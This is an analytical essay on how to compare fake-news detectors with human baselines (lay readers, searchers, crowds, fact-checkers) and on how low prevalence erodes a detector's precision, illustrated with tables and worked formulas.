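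The evidence is contradictory on whether seeing a headline's source helps people judge it. In Sultan and colleagues' American data, people's ability to tell true from false (d′) was 0.44 higher when the source was shown, enough to raise an unbiased judge from 70 to about 77 percent accuracy. Pfänder and Altay found no reliable effect, and their estimate was slightly negative. Both teams mostly compared experiments that showed sources with other experiments that didn't, and those experiments may have differed in many other ways. It is therefore unclear how much the source helped in these tests, though a familiar outlet's name is plainly useful when the outlet is reliable.

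How participants are recruited matters at least as much. In the American data, people from Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.6 higher than people from Lucid, another online recruitment service, enough to raise an unbiased judge's accuracy from 70 to almost 80 percent. Sultan and colleagues suggest that Mechanical Turk workers may be more attentive or more used to such tasks. In worldwide data, Pfänder and Altay found better discernment in American samples than elsewhere, with a d of about 1.2 compared with 1.0.

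Democrats told true news from false better than Republicans did, both in the pooled American data and in the experiment by Dobbs and colleagues. The gap in that experiment remained when the team used a smaller set of headlines, with equal numbers of true and false ones favourable to each party. The check matters because 54 of the 70 false headlines in the full set favoured Republicans, so believing whatever suited their party could by itself have lowered Republicans' scores enough to produce a gap.

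The other effect is on response bias. People answer "true" more readily when a headline suits their politics, whether or not the headline is true. Sultan and colleagues found no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false. Pfänder and Altay found the same pattern internationally. Most of the bias came from excessive doubt about unwelcome news, with no clear sign of gullibility about welcome news. Equally skilled participants would therefore show lower recall on a test where most false headlines suit their politics than on one where most do not.

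### Why news is easier than lies

People are much worse at detecting lies than at telling true news from false. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time, classifying 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies correctly. These judges leaned towards belief, unlike the readers in most news experiments.

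Pfänder and Altay argue that people have better clues for spotting false news than for spotting lies. The words and gestures that people associate with lying are mostly unreliable guides. But the news outlets that people trust least tend to be the ones that fact-checkers rate lowest, and false news is often more sensational or more politically slanted than true news. Readers can also compare a headline with what they already know about the world, which is little help in judging whether a stranger in a laboratory is telling the truth about a holiday.

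### From selected headlines to everyday reading

About 70 percent is a fair estimate of lay participants' accuracy when they judge selected headlines, mostly without looking anything up, in sets with roughly as many false items as true ones. The two Michigan annotators scored similarly, at 70 to 80 percent, although they read longer excerpts. The 70 percent figure is a weaker baseline for a detector that processes whole articles, because few of the pooled experiments showed people whole articles.

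It is weaker still as an estimate of how often people are fooled in daily life. Experimenters show every participant false headlines and require an answer. Outside the experiment, people choose many of their sources, and Pfänder and Altay suggest that they may protect themselves mainly by avoiding unreliable ones. Someone who would believe half the stories on a dubious website is in little danger from them if they never visit it, so the experiments could overstate the harm false news does. They could also overstate people's vigilance, because being asked whether a headline is accurate makes people think about accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling through a feed.

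People can also hold off judging a story they are unsure about. In the experiment by Dobbs and colleagues, participants rated their confidence after every answer and were generally less confident when they were wrong. They averaged 0.86 on a measure where 1 means that a person's confidence tracks their correctness as well as their ability to tell true from false allows. A forced choice between true and false doesn't record this confidence. An unsure reader can wait for other outlets to report the story or search for more information, but Aslett and colleagues, who used fresh headlines, found that searching can make false news seem more believable.

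Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested people under conditions closer to ordinary ones. For two weeks, 110 students at a German university received three phone notifications a day, each leading to a news item that the BBC or Germany's Tagesschau had just published. About a third of the time, they saw a version into which OpenAI's GPT-4 had inserted false information. The students rated how accurate each item seemed on a five-point scale, giving true items an average of 3.61 and altered ones 2.63.

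Relative to the variation in ratings, that gap is a Cohen's d of about 0.86, lower than the 1.12 from the pooled experiments. The false items were harder to spot in one respect, because each was a rewritten real report with no disreputable source to give it away. When students had only seven seconds to read an item, the gap shrank by about a quarter, almost entirely because they found the false versions more believable. Even this experiment asked for a verdict on every item and then told students whether the item had been altered, so they had more reason to be on their guard than someone glancing at news on a phone.

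## Which people should a detector be compared with?

The usual human baseline is lay readers who judge selected headlines on their own, and they are right about 70 percent of the time. A platform or newsroom could instead have readers search the web before they judge, pool the verdicts of many readers, or pay professional fact-checkers. A detector that matches unaided readers may still do worse than any of these.

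Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested how well Americans judged news articles with and without a search engine. Each day they picked the most popular article from each of five groups of news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict became the label. In the first of five experiments, readers who were not encouraged to search rated false or misleading articles as true about 30 percent of the time. Across all five, these readers recognised 65 to 80 percent of the true articles from mainstream sites. They could also answer "could not determine", so not all of the other 70 percent of their answers on false articles were correct.

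### Readers who can search

Media literacy guides often advise people to look up a suspicious story. In the first experiment, 3,006 people judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random group of them to search first. Searching made people more likely to believe both false and true articles. The other four experiments gave similar results for false articles. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column averages the effects on true and false articles, counting any answer other than "true" as a verdict of fake.

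| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +0.8 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 3. Same people before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.0 |
| 4. Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −1.9 |
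| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +2.2 |

The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. Searching mostly shifted people's response bias towards "true" and left their accuracy about the same. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

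In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. When they looked up a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15 percent for true articles. Searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Sixty-three percent of searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none.

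These labels are somewhat uncertain because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still raised belief in these articles, but in two of four experiments its effect on participants' true-or-false verdicts was no longer statistically significant.

Other researchers have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people lowered their average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9 after an internet search. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers look for evidence about each article and paste in a link to the best evidence they found. These workers' ratings agreed more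 closely with journalists' ratings than did those of workers who only read the article.

That task was more demanding than a suggestion to search, and the articles were weeks or months old. The workers may also have been more careful to begin with, since only 28 percent of those assigned to the search task passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41 percent of those assigned to read. A baseline of "people with internet access" is therefore too vague unless it specifies how soon after publication they searched, what instructions they had and who dropped out.

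### Crowds

If 25 readers were each right 70 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on 98 percent of articles. Real crowds do much worse because people make many of the same mistakes, so a convincing fake can fool most of a crowd of any size.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested crowds on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They paid 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 20 articles each from the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online. The researchers then averaged the ratings of 26 workers at a time, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, to classify each article as true or not true. When workers could see the source, these crowds were right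 on 82.6 percent of the articles on which the three professionals had been unanimous and 74.2 percent of the rest.

Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd could match a fact-checker. They measured agreement by the correlation between ratings, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rating of 22 workers had a correlation of 0.66 with the average rating of the three professionals, whereas the professionals' correlation with one another was 0.62. But Resnick and colleagues pointed out that this comparison favours the crowd, because an average of three people's ratings is less affected by individual quirks than one person's ratings are. When the crowd and a fact-checker each have to predict another fact-checker's ratings, the crowd does slightly worse.

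*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported a less favourable result. Roughly 90 Americans, as well as professional fact-checkers, judged each of 135 popular articles from low-quality sites within 72 hours of publication. According to *A Modest Ox*, the team's own account of the work in Tech Policy Press, simple votes by ordinary crowds were less than 63 percent accurate. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64 percent, and the best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68 percent.

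A single professional matched the most common answer of the other professionals on 72.8 percent of these articles, and on 69.4 percent of those used to test the machine-learning methods. A score of about 70 percent can therefore describe either fact-checkers judging difficult new articles or lay readers judging selected headlines. The lead over the crowd is uncertain, though. Resnick and colleagues calculated that with 135 articles, an accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

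Their own study used 368 articles from both of these collections. They collected ratings of each article from four journalists and from 54 lay workers in each of three conditions, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives among the workers. They calculated how many workers it took to predict another journalist's rating as accurately as one, two or three journalists could.

| What the workers did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
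|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read evidence that others had found | 4 | 14 | more than 54 |

Workers who searched for themselves made noisier judgments than those who read the same few links, but averaging removes noise, not shared mistakes. That probably explains why large groups of independent searchers did best. The judgments of two individual searchers had an average correlation of only 0.47, but the average judgments of two groups of eighteen had a correlation of 0.94. On political articles from the Facebook collection, even 54 searchers could not match three journalists, though this result is uncertain because there were only 109 such articles.

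Crowds are now a practical alternative for platforms. According to *Trust the crowd*, X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok have introduced, tested or announced systems in which users write notes on misleading posts. The experiments are an imperfect guide to these systems because the researchers assigned articles to paid workers, while platform volunteers can choose which posts to check. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media*, consider such efforts valuable but no replacement for professionals.

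### Professional fact-checkers

A professional with plenty of time and access to sources should be the hardest baseline to beat, but none of these studies quite tested that. The fact-checkers in the study by Godel and colleagues relied on internet research and did not do the slower parts of their job, such as phoning the people involved. The team expected that the fact-checkers would have agreed more often if they had. Professionals also decide which claims deserve attention, a skill that accuracy scores don't measure. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a method for choosing claims by the harm they could cause.

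Fact-checkers often disagree with each other. The three who worked for Allen and colleagues could rate an article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3 percent of the articles, two agreed on another 42 percent, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7 percent. On average, a pair of fact-checkers agreed on about 63 percent of articles (49.3 + 42/3, since only one of the three possible pairs matches when two out of three agree). After a trial round, the researchers discussed the disagreements with the fact-checkers and found that they were reasoned rather than careless.

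Established fact-checking organisations do not always agree on labels. For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected more than 22,000 fact-checks that Snopes and PolitiFact had published between 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims and matched 749 from Snopes with claims at PolitiFact. The two organisations had given identical ratings to 69.6 percent of them. When the researchers merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", agreement rose to 74.2 percent.

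They then read the 228 pairs with different ratings. In 98, the ratings differed because Snopes has more categories, including "miscaptioned" and "satire". In 59, the two organisations had focused on different aspects of a claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not received a 21 percent pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because members' office budgets had gone up. In another 57, the two organisations had not really checked the same claim. In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had found it false, in one case three days later. That left one contradiction, over whether Ben Carson had called for illegal immigrants caught voting to lose their citizenship.

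Snopes and PolitiFact agree on 70 percent of the 749 claims by one count and on all but one by another. The second count is good evidence that they rarely reach opposite conclusions about the same facts. But a benchmark compares only labels, so a program that repeated PolitiFact's ratings would score about 70 percent against Snopes's on these claims, or 75 percent without the 57 false matches.

Agreement is much better on clear cases. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements between "half true" and "mostly false". *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) studied the same two organisations' verdicts on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. They agreed moderately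 on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was basically true or false. The choice of statements probably raised agreement, since it left out most of those that a fact-checker might have accepted.

A graded scale has more boundaries between ratings than a true-or-false label, and two people with the same evidence can give the same claim different ratings. This is more likely for a politician's misleading use of a real statistic, which may be close to two boundaries, than for an invented papal endorsement, which is far from all of them. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, described assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and noted that editors' standards may drift over time.

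The right agreement figure to use therefore depends on the detector's task. A detector that looks for fabricated stories can fairly be compared with professionals judging clear cases, who agree very often. We should expect much lower agreement from a detector that assigns six grades of truthfulness, even if it performs as well as a fact-checker.

### The ceiling set by the labels

Because fact-checkers can disagree, a high score is limited in what it can mean. If a benchmark takes its labels from one organisation, a detector gets a perfect score by matching that organisation's verdict every time, even on claims where an equally competent organisation would disagree. A detector trained on thousands of PolitiFact ratings can learn PolitiFact's habits, such as where it draws the line between "half true" and "mostly false". The detector might then predict PolitiFact's ratings better than a Snopes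 journalist could, without being better at establishing facts.

Mistaken labels can also hide skill. Suppose that each item is either true or fake, that a share q of the labels are correct, and that a detector is really right on a share a of the items. If its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If 90 percent of the labels are correct, a detector that is really right 75 percent of the time scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent. The second term covers items on which the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore match. A perfect detector scores 90 percent. Label errors also shrink the measured gap between two judges, so a real difference of 5 points appears as 4. But if the detector has learned to repeat the mistakes in the labels, its score will be too high, and a human baseline won't get the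 same boost.

### Choosing the alternative

Defenders of the lay baseline can reasonably reply that most readers have no fact-checker to consult. Professional fact-checkers are also becoming harder to find. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) cites a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations in which three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. If readers without a browser warning would realistically have no other help, then the unaided lay reader is the right baseline, and a detector that did slightly better could be worth having.

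The same score would be a poor argument for replacing a newsroom's fact-checkers. It would also be of little use to a platform that could hire a crowd of raters. Allen and colleagues estimated that ten quick ratings cost about 90 cents per article. Resnick and colleagues paid a dollar per rating when workers had to search, so matching one journalist cost about four dollars. A detector less accurate than such a crowd could still be the better choice for a million posts a day, but the argument for it would then be its cost and speed.

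### What a fair comparison needs

The detector and the people it is compared with should judge the same items, whichever people a researcher chooses. Researchers often ignore this rule outside fake-news detection too. Tedeschi and colleagues, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), found that on well-known tests of language understanding, people had often judged only a small part of the material used to score the machines. Cowley and colleagues (2022) also recommend matching the trials given to each, as part of their framework for comparing people with machine-learning systems.

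The detector and the people should also have the same information, unless the purpose is to compare them as they would normally work. If the detector can search the web, the people should be able to search it too. If it has trained on hundreds of labelled examples, they should see at least a few. A researcher who wants to compare a detector with a fact-checker's usual practice should let the fact-checker make phone calls, and should state that this is the comparison being made.

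Readers also need to know who the people were and why they might have tried hard. Resnick and colleagues excluded workers who failed a quiz on the instructions or got fewer than two of four political knowledge questions right. They also asked the workers to predict other people's opinions and warned that very poor predictions would disqualify them. These measures make the crowd more careful but less typical. Allen and colleagues paid a flat fee, with no bonus for agreeing with fact-checkers, because a bonus would have let critics who consider fact-checkers biased say the same of the crowd. Wei and colleagues (2025) made a checklist for reporting such details and used it to identify shortcomings in 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models.

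A fair comparison also needs enough items. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 74 percent and a human baseline's is 70 percent, roughly the Michigan scores on crowd-written stories. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of finding one that isn't there. If the detector and the people judge separate sets of items, the number needed on each side is approximately:

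n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.74 and p₂ = 0.70, this gives 7.84 × 0.4024/0.0016, or about 1,970 items per side. A test with 480 items per side, the size of the crowd-written set, would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Having both sides judge the same items usually reduces the number, because they tend to find the same items hard. If D is the share of items on which exactly one of them is right, the number needed is approximately:

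n = 7.84 × [D − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the detector's and the person's errors are independent, D is about 40 percent and the comparison still needs about 1,970 items, although both now judge the same ones. If D is 30 percent, as it was between the two Michigan annotators, about 1,460 items are enough, and at 20 percent, about 970 are. If the detector and the person tend to make different mistakes, the comparison needs more items than the unpaired formula suggests.

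These formulas leave out differences between people, which matter most when there are only two annotators, as in the Michigan study. If individual accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the average of two people has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than the whole difference in question. Reducing that error to one point takes 64 people. Research on lay readers often uses large groups. The median sample in the synthesis by Pfänder and Altay had 482 participants, who typically judged about 20 items each. Professional baselines are much less reliable because they are based on only three, four or six people.

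## How many errors does a 70 percent detector make when most news is true?

Most of the tests described so far contained roughly as many fake items as true ones. Ordinary news feeds contain far more true items than fake ones, so a larger share of a detector's warnings will be wrong even if it works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose a detector with 70 percent recall and 70 percent specificity labels a million items. It catches 70 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the true items. The results depend on the prevalence:

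| Prevalence | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | True items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 70% |
| 10% | 70,000 | 30,000 | 270,000 | 20.6% |
| 1% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 297,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.15% | 1,050 | 450 | 299,550 | 0.35% |

The detector is 70 percent accurate in every row, but when 1 percent of news is fake, it raises about 42 false alarms for every fake it catches.

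### The arithmetic of precision

Call the prevalence p, the recall r and the specificity s. Out of N items, pN are fake, and the detector flags a share r of them, which makes prN correct flags. The other (1 − p)N items are true, and it flags a share 1 − s of those, which makes (1 − p)(1 − s)N false alarms. Since N cancels out, the precision is:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If 1 percent of stories are fake and a detector is right about 70 percent of both fake and true stories, then 0.007/(0.007 + 0.297), or 2.3 percent, of the stories it flags are fake. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for rare events, and warns that people who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones.

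Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives the odds that a flagged item is fake:

odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − s)

The first factor is the odds that an item is fake before the detector checks it, and the second depends only on the detector. Here the second factor is 0.7/0.3, so a flag multiplies the odds by 2.33. If the starting odds are even, a flagged item has a 70 percent probability of being fake, but if they are 1 to 99, the probability is only 2.3 percent. At those same 1 to 99 odds, an item the detector doesn't flag has a 0.43 percent probability of being fake, down from 1 percent. Psychologists call ignoring the starting odds the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980.

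When fakes are rare, a detector can be highly accurate and still work poorly. At 1 percent prevalence, a program that labels everything true is 99 percent accurate and catches none of the 10,000 fakes. Accuracy also changes with prevalence whenever recall and specificity differ. The imaginary detectors A and B were both 70 percent accurate on a balanced test. At 1 percent prevalence, A, which has 90 percent recall and 50 percent specificity, would be 50.4 percent accurate. B, which has 50 percent recall and 90 percent specificity, would be 89.6 percent accurate, but fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be right.

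People with 70 percent recall and specificity who labeled every item in the stream would also raise 42 false alarms for every fake they found. Low precision therefore doesn't make the detector worse than a person, but it is a strong reason not to act on either one's verdicts about a whole news feed.

### How much a better detector helps

The next table gives the precision of four detectors, each with equal recall and specificity.

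| Recall and specificity | 50% prevalence | 10% | 1% | 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 20.6% | 2.3% | 0.35% |
| 80% | 80% | 30.8% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 98% | 84.5% | 33.1% | 6.9% |

*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates the risk that a text is viral misinformation, and its error rates roughly match the second row. A language model scores each text on 19 traits, such as emotional language and logical fallacies, and a statistical model combines the scores. On 153 test texts, about half of them false, the tool missed roughly a fifth of the false ones and flagged roughly a fifth of the true ones. The third row shows the standard Osman calls "super accurate". If 1 percent of items were false, only one in twelve of that detector's flags would be right.

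At that prevalence, even the 98 percent detector would be wrong about two-thirds of the items it flagged. It would catch 9,800 of the 10,000 fakes, but it would also flag 2 percent of the 990,000 true items, or 19,800.

For half of a detector's flags to be right, its false alarms can't outnumber the fakes it catches. Among one million items, of which 1 percent are fake, a detector with 70 percent recall catches 7,000 of the 10,000 fakes. It can therefore raise at most 7,000 false alarms among the 990,000 true items, which requires a specificity of about 99.3 percent. Improving recall raises precision much less, since a detector that caught every fake but still had 70 percent specificity would have a precision of 3.3 percent.

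In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) tested fake-news detection on ISOT, a widely used collection that combines articles from one news agency with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. One simple detector, which weighs the words and two-word phrases in an article, had 99 percent precision on a test set that was 46 percent fake. Its precision fell to 56 percent on articles from other subject categories, of which 12 percent were fake, although its recall fell only from 97 to 93 percent.

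Lower prevalence explains only part of this fall in precision. The published figures imply that the detector flagged 0.8 percent of the true articles in the first test and 9.9 percent in the second. Precision would have been about 94 percent if only the prevalence had changed, and about 89 percent if only the error rates had changed. A rise in false alarms that lowers precision modestly on a balanced test can therefore lower it much more when fakes are rare.

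### How common is fake news?

The number of errors depends on what counts as fake and what total the fakes are measured against. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) combined large panels of American television viewers and internet users from 2016 to 2018. People spent an average of 460 minutes a day on all media, including drama, games and music. Fake news took up 0.15 percent of that time, or about 40 seconds.

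News of every kind took up at most 14.2 percent of the total, so fake news was about 1 percent of news consumption. Most of the rest was television. People spent only 9.7 minutes a day on online news, and 40 seconds is about 7 percent of that. The prevalence of fake news is therefore 0.15, 1 or 7 percent, depending on whether the 40 seconds is compared with the total, all news or online news. The 70 percent detector would have a precision of 0.35, 2.3 and 15 percent at those prevalences, respectively.

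These are shares of time, which can differ from shares of the items a detector labels. The researchers also classified almost everything by its publisher. They counted all time spent on 98 websites, including hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart, as fake news, which probably made the estimate too high. But they could not count false stories from generally reliable outlets, or false posts that didn't link to one of the sites. About 2 percent of the desktop panel read more fake news than mainstream news, but most of these people read very little online news of any kind.

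Two surveys of social media posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, produced much higher results. For the first, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), the team searched five platforms for about 100 terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. A sixth platform, LinkedIn, supplied a random sample of its posts. The team then drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving widely viewed posts a higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. The *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) repeated the exercise with posts from October 2025.

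Both reports exclude from the denominator irrelevant posts, abusive posts, and "borderline" posts that support a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the first survey and calculated the share with and without these exclusions. Its figures differ slightly from the original report's.

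| Share of posts that were false or misleading | Spring 2025, all labelled posts | Spring 2025, narrower denominator | October 2025, narrower denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 11.2% | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| Facebook | 7.1% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| X | 5.9% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| YouTube | 3.8% | 6.8% | 12.3% |
| Instagram | 4.4% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| LinkedIn | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Even the first column probably overstates the share in an ordinary feed. The researchers chose topics that attract misinformation, and half of their search terms were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers dropped a term of either kind if the first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. A language model also removed many off-topic posts before the team drew its sample. LinkedIn's figures may be lowest partly because its posts came from a random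 sample rather than a search. The surveys also counted any false or misleading claim that might harm the public, a much broader category than fabricated news stories.

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the choice of search terms was the largest source of uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for TikTok was 17.9 to 22.6 percent when they accounted only for the random sampling of posts, but widened to 12.6 to 25.5 percent when they also accounted for chance in the choice of search terms. Estimates differed even more between countries, with 43 percent for TikTok in French and 8 percent in Polish.

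Which of these estimates applies depends on the stream the detector will process. The 70 percent detector would have a precision of 44 percent on a stream like the October TikTok sample, but 2.3 percent on one like the LinkedIn sample. Whoever deploys the detector needs to know the prevalence in its stream after any keyword search or user reports have narrowed it.

Counting the detector's flags is a poor way to find out. The 70 percent detector flags 30.4 percent of items when 1 percent are fake and 34 percent when 10 percent are. If f is the share of items flagged, the prevalence is:

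p = (f + s − 1)/(r + s − 1)

This calculation is right only if recall and specificity are known very precisely. If the specificity were really 69 percent, a stream with 1 percent fakes would produce a flag rate of 31.4 percent, and someone who assumed 70 percent would calculate a prevalence of 3.5 percent. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, gives a similar warning about its own results. Two models labelled the same 1.29 percent of posts as misinformation, but the paper says this is not an estimate of prevalence. Its test set deliberately contained enough examples of both kinds of post, so the models' scores might not hold for the whole collection.

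### When is a flag enough to act on?

Whether a detector is precise enough to justify acting on its flags depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Elkan (2001) set out a general theory of this problem in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose an item has probability q of being fake, and that correct decisions do no harm. Acting on the item, for example by removing it, does harm F if it is true, and leaving it alone does harm M if it is fake.

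The expected cost of acting is (1 − q)F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is qM. Acting is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to:

q > F/(F + M)

If removing a true story is four times as bad as leaving a fake one up, removing flagged stories does less harm than leaving them up only if more than 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of them are fake. For the 70 percent detector, that share is only 70 percent even when half of all stories are fake. If 1 percent of a million stories are fake, removing everything it flags would take down 297,000 true stories and miss 3,000 fakes. Counting each fake left up as one unit of harm, that is 297,000 × 4 + 3,000, or 1,191,000 units, compared with 10,000 for removing nothing. To reach the 80 percent threshold at this prevalence, a detector that catches 70 percent of fakes would have to leave about 99.8 percent of true stories unflagged.

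Many detectors give a probability instead of a verdict, and that probability has to be adjusted when the share of fake items differs from the share in the test used for calibration. If a detector was calibrated on a test where half the items were fake, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an item is fake. If only 1 percent of items are fake, the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 3.9 percent. The detector would have to give a score of about 0.9975 before the real probability reached 0.8.

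People may not agree on how serious each type of error is, or be able to put numbers on it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose an alternative for AI-text detectors. An organisation first decides what share of human-written texts it is willing to flag by mistake, such as 0.5 percent. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under this cap and compares how much AI text each one catches.

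For fake news, a 0.5 percent cap on the false-alarm rate would allow 4,950 false alarms per million items at 1 percent prevalence. A detector that still caught 70 percent of the fakes would then be right about 59 percent of the time when it flagged something. The 70 percent detector discriminates too weakly to do this. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, its d′, which measures how well it separates fake items from true ones, is 1.05. A threshold strict enough to meet the cap would reduce its recall to about 6 percent, so it would catch about 630 fakes, and only about 11 percent of its flags would be right.

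### One detector's errors and many people's

Suppose 100,000 people see the same true story. If each independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, about 30,000 will do so. If a platform instead shows everyone the verdict of one detector with the same error rate, there is a 30 percent chance that all 100,000 see the story labelled fake; otherwise, none do. The expected number of errors is the same, but the detector's errors all fall on the same stories, so the publisher of a wrongly flagged story cannot reach anyone on that platform without the label.

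The contrast is weaker in practice, because people make many of the same mistakes. A central detector's error is also easier to correct, because once someone notices it, the platform can change the verdict for everyone, whereas nobody can reach all the readers who dismissed a true story on their own. But if the error comes from a pattern the detector has learned, such as treating an unusual writing style as a sign of fakery, correcting one verdict won't prevent the same mistake on other stories.

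The problem grows if many platforms use the same detector. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it. Everyone using the shared rule makes the same mistakes, which independent evaluators would not all make, even if they were noisier.

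Using detectors from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that both forecast 60 percent have the same error whatever happens, even if each is well calibrated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models can agree more than chance would predict just because some questions are hard for all of them.

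If detectors make the same errors because some items are hard to classify, people may make those errors too, and the detector isn't at fault. A second detector would still be a poor check on the first. Suppose a platform ran a second 70 percent detector on the 304,000 items that the first had flagged. If the two detectors' errors were independent, 4,900 fakes and 89,100 true items would still be flagged, a precision of 5.2 percent. If both made exactly the same errors, all 297,000 false alarms would remain.

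### Using the detector as a filter

The case for a 70 percent detector is much stronger if its flags only decide what people read first. At 1 percent prevalence, it flags 304,000 of a million items, including 7,000 of the 10,000 fakes. Reviewers who read only the flagged items cover about 30 percent of the stream and see 70 percent of the fakes. The same number of items chosen at random would contain about 3,040 fakes. Reviewers therefore read about 43 flagged items per fake, compared with 100 items chosen at random. If ten quick crowd ratings cost about 90 cents per item, as in the crowd study of articles flagged by Facebook, the cost per fake falls from $90 to about $39.

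Few organisations could review 304,000 items, but a detector that gives probabilities can also rank them. With the same bell curves, the 10,000 items with the highest scores would contain about 950 fakes, compared with 100 in a random selection of that size. The detector would do great damage if it removed stories automatically, but it could help a small team of reviewers find more than nine times as many fakes for the same amount of work.

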